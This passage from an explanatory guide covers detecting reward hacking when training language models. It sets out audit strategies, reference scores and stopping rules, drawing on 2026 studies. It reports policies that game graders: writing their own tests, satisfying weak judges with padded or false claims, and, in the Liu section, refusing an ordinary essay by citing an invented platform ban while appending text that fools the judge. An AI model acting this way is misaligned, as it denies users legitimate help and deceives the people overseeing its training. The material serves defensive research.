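*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to use a limited number of audits. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B solved LeetCode programming problems and could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. Training started from a checkpoint at which 24% of outputs were exploits, meaning they passed the grader but failed the real tests. An output earned a reward of 3.5 if it passed the grader and 0.5 if it failed but was properly formatted.

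| Accepted outputs audited | New reward for a caught exploit | Exploits in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, chosen one by one at random | −2.5 | 46% to 56% |
| A third, in whole groups chosen at random | −2.5 | 36% to 52% |
| A third, in whole groups with the fewest accepted outputs first | −2.5 | Near zero |
| All | 0.5 | 1% to 21% |
| All | −2.5 | Near zero |

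Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted outputs first works because an accepted exploit gets its largest advantage there (see the earlier table of advantages). This method also needed about half as many labels as random selection, because the budget was a share of the accepted outputs and exploits soon disappeared. A budget of 20% of accepted outputs was enough in both runs that used it, but 10% failed in both.

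The reward for a caught exploit mattered as much as the selection. In the earlier example of eight wrong outputs, the only one that the judge accepted got an advantage of 2.47. If an audit lowers its reward from 1 to 0, the group has no effect on training, so training doesn't discourage the exploit. If the audit lowers the reward to −1, the advantage becomes −2.47. Li and colleagues set the reward for a caught exploit to twice the reward for failing minus the reward for passing, which is −1 here.

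Random audits failed here even though they were more frequent than those that worked for Moya and colleagues, probably because the corrections differ. In a second environment, Li and colleagues tried random audits with a larger penalty to make up for the exploits the audits missed. This suppressed cheating, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the fewest-first method. They attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections.

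These experiments used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, lasted 40 steps, and relied on a stronger check that took few resources to run and was treated as error-free. The fewest-first method selects outputs that contain unusually many exploits, so the team needs a separate random sample to estimate the judge's error rates.

### Two curves and a stopping rule

Most teams can start with a simpler check, a second score that doesn't affect the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this comparison for reward models in a 2023 paper on overoptimization. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup, in which a stronger "gold-standard" judge labels the data for training a smaller judge and later evaluates the policy trained on the smaller judge's scores. Typically, the smaller judge's scores keep rising while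 the gold-standard judge's scores start to fall.

In an actual run, the auditor sets aside a fixed set of prompts before training. At set intervals, the current policy answers them, and the judge and the reference score the same answers. Reusing the prompts makes changes easier to detect, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. The answers and the reference labels must be new each time. Suppose the results look like this:

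| Step | Judge's average score | Reference's average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The gap between the judge's score and the reference score at step 0 only means the judge is more lenient than the reference. By step 200 the gap has doubled, but the policy is still improving, so the auditor should let the run continue and read the outputs where the two scores differ most. After step 200 the reference score falls, but an auditor who looked only at the judge's scores would pick step 400 as the best checkpoint.

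The team should write down a stopping rule before the run starts. Otherwise, people who want the run to succeed can dismiss each bad result as noise, especially while the training reward is still rising. One possible rule is to stop the run when the reference score is at least 3 points below its best value at two audits in a row, then return to the checkpoint with the best score. Here the rule would stop the run at step 400 and restore the policy from step 200.

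Requiring two bad readings in a row prevents most false alarms. If chance alone produced a bad reading at 5% of audits, and these errors were independent, a run with 20 audits would have a 64% probability of at least one bad reading but only about a 4% probability of two in a row. The drawback is that training continues for one more interval after the first bad reading.

The best checkpoint's reference score will usually be too high, because the team chose the checkpoint for that score. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be almost 4 points too high on average. The team therefore needs new prompts and labels for its final estimate of the policy's quality.

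The reference also can't be part of the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second judge that inspected patches after they passed the tests. Patches it classified as exploits received no reward. Such a filter may reduce hacking, but the policy then trains against the second judge too, so the team can't use that judge as its reference. The developers also looked for identical or very similar patches that had received different grades, a check that can reveal an unstable grader without reference labels.

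### A weak judge, a strong judge and an incomplete rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used this design on medical and science questions. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, earned rewards for meeting criteria written for each question. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 training iterations, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the policy's answers to 300 test questions against the same criteria. The panel's verdicts did not affect the reward.

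With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria, meaning those it had credited since the previous checkpoint, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 130, the share is 65%.

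| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, first measurement | 39% | 63% |
| Weak judge, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong judge, throughout training | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

The rise in this share suggests that the policy was exploiting the weak judge, not just running out of real improvements to make. The share didn't rise with the strong judge, and the gap between the two rewards widened. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in medicine.

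The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted on-topic content that didn't make the required point. An auditor could therefore write test cases for these errors before training, whichever judge the team uses.

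The medical runs also show that a stopping rule could preserve gains from training. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's own scores peaked at or near the end of training, so someone watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop earlier.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need the panel. They show the policy the criteria, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be if it had not seen the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues,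 which rules out a guarantee but still allows a useful indicator. Mahmoud and colleagues could tell that the indicator worked only because they had the panel's scores to compare it with.

Using a better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the criteria, but chose the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it compared them without the criteria. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

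The criteria probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The strong judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine and reduced it even more in science, but it could not penalise faults that the criteria left out.

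HealthBench scores did not reveal this problem, since the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on the benchmark until the end of training. Most of HealthBench's criteria reward a response for including something, so the benchmark has the same weakness as the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the models on their panel may share errors with the training judges. They also have not tested whether adding criteria for undesirable content would prevent the decline.

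### When the policy fools the reference too

Liu and colleagues found a case in which both curves rose and the policy still became useless. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

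All the judges that scored without reasoning first, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, produced the usual pattern, in which the scores they gave approached the maximum while the gold-standard judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. Agreement with the gold-standard judge, measured before training, would not have predicted this difference, because it was slightly higher for the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning (0.88) than for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.86).

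Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the smaller reasoning judge. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused and claimed that a platform policy banned such texts. It then added an end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented rule that prohibited exactly this request. The model used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The gold-standard judge still gave these outputs high scores after they rewrote its instructions to target the strategy.

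The outputs also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare two answers, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, it scored 39%. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. This second policy added invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met.

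The reasoning judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained such judges without the written reasoning, the policies fooled only the training judge, and the gold-standard scores fell. This suggests that the original reasoning judges had learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one could also fool the other.

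No stopping rule based on these two curves would have ended the run, but anyone who read a few of the late outputs would have seen the problem. Different judges often make the same mistakes, as described earlier, so the second score has to come from a different kind of reference:

| Score used in training | Reference likely to share its errors | Reference of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with a list of criteria | Stronger model with the same list | Expert who reads the whole answer without the list |
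| LLM judge of code | Another LLM judge | Hidden tests, and a maintainer's review of some patches |
| Unit tests | More tests based on the same incomplete description | Maintainer who tries to break the program |
| Reward model trained on quick human ratings | More quick ratings | Experts with sources and enough time, or later outcomes |

Even if another model is the only affordable reference for most audits, people should read some randomly chosen outputs in each audit. They should also read outputs whenever a score suddenly jumps, because a jump like the one in Liu and colleagues' runs can mean that the policy has learned to raise its score without producing better outputs.

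### How often to check

An outside check can measure the policy or supply part of its reward, and these uses need different schedules. Egashira and colleagues tested a check that supplies part of the reward by replacing their flawed verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. With flaws that would otherwise have made training level off early, using the correct verifier every 10 steps was mostly enough to keep the policy improving. With the flaw that caused collapse, that schedule only slowed the decline, and the correct verifier had to be used every second step to prevent the decline.

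Even then, the policies usually kept the exploit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier therefore accepted every answer, and only the steps with the correct verifier provided a training signal. If a team later stopped using the correct verifier, its policy would still trigger the flaw.

Fewer checks may be enough if the team chooses them well. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers treated the majority answer within each group as correct. Obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for audits.

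Measurements should be spaced more closely than the time in which serious damage could occur. That time varied widely in the experiments. The near-miss verifier failed within 50 steps, the policy trained against the weak medical judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200, and Liu and colleagues' policies changed abruptly after 700 steps or more. The team can use an estimate of exposure to predict roughly when the first known exploit will appear, but it also has to keep checking after that, because other exploits may take longer.

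Frequent audits with expert labels are expensive. Twenty audits of 200 outputs each need 4,000 labels. The team can use automatic references often and people less often. For example, it could run hidden tests every 25 steps, have someone read 20 random outputs every 100 steps, and commission a full expert audit at the beginning, middle and end. Twenty outputs are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to notice a trick that appears in most of them. Even if a trick appears in only 15% of outputs, a random 20 will include at least one example 96% of the time.

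### What to report about a run

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They propose a protocol whose main items are:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings, including how it extracts answers, and separately what graded the final evaluation |
| Errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J and its margin of error, measured on outputs from the policy being trained, once when the run begins and again when it finishes; results of deliberate attempts to fool the verifier; the share of invalid responses |
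| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward, the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and the variation between repeated runs |
| Evaluation | More than one family of models, comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, benchmarks newer than the model, and results by problem and category |
| Data | Checks of the reference labels, and the released verdicts and code |

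Several of these items address mistakes that an average would hide. In one of the reviewed studies, models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%, although their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Comparison runs with random rewards show whether a model would have improved even without informative rewards, as the Qwen model mentioned earlier did.

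The protocol also includes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, alongside accuracy on a single attempt. Training a model on wrong answer keys taken from its own mistakes lowered its pass@k below the untrained model's when k was greater than 1.

Error rates measured at the start and end of training show that a judge has become less reliable, but not when. A team that audits during training can also publish both curves with their intervals, the dates and sizes of the audits, and the stopping rule written before the run. If the team overrode the rule, it should report the reading that triggered the rule and why it continued training.
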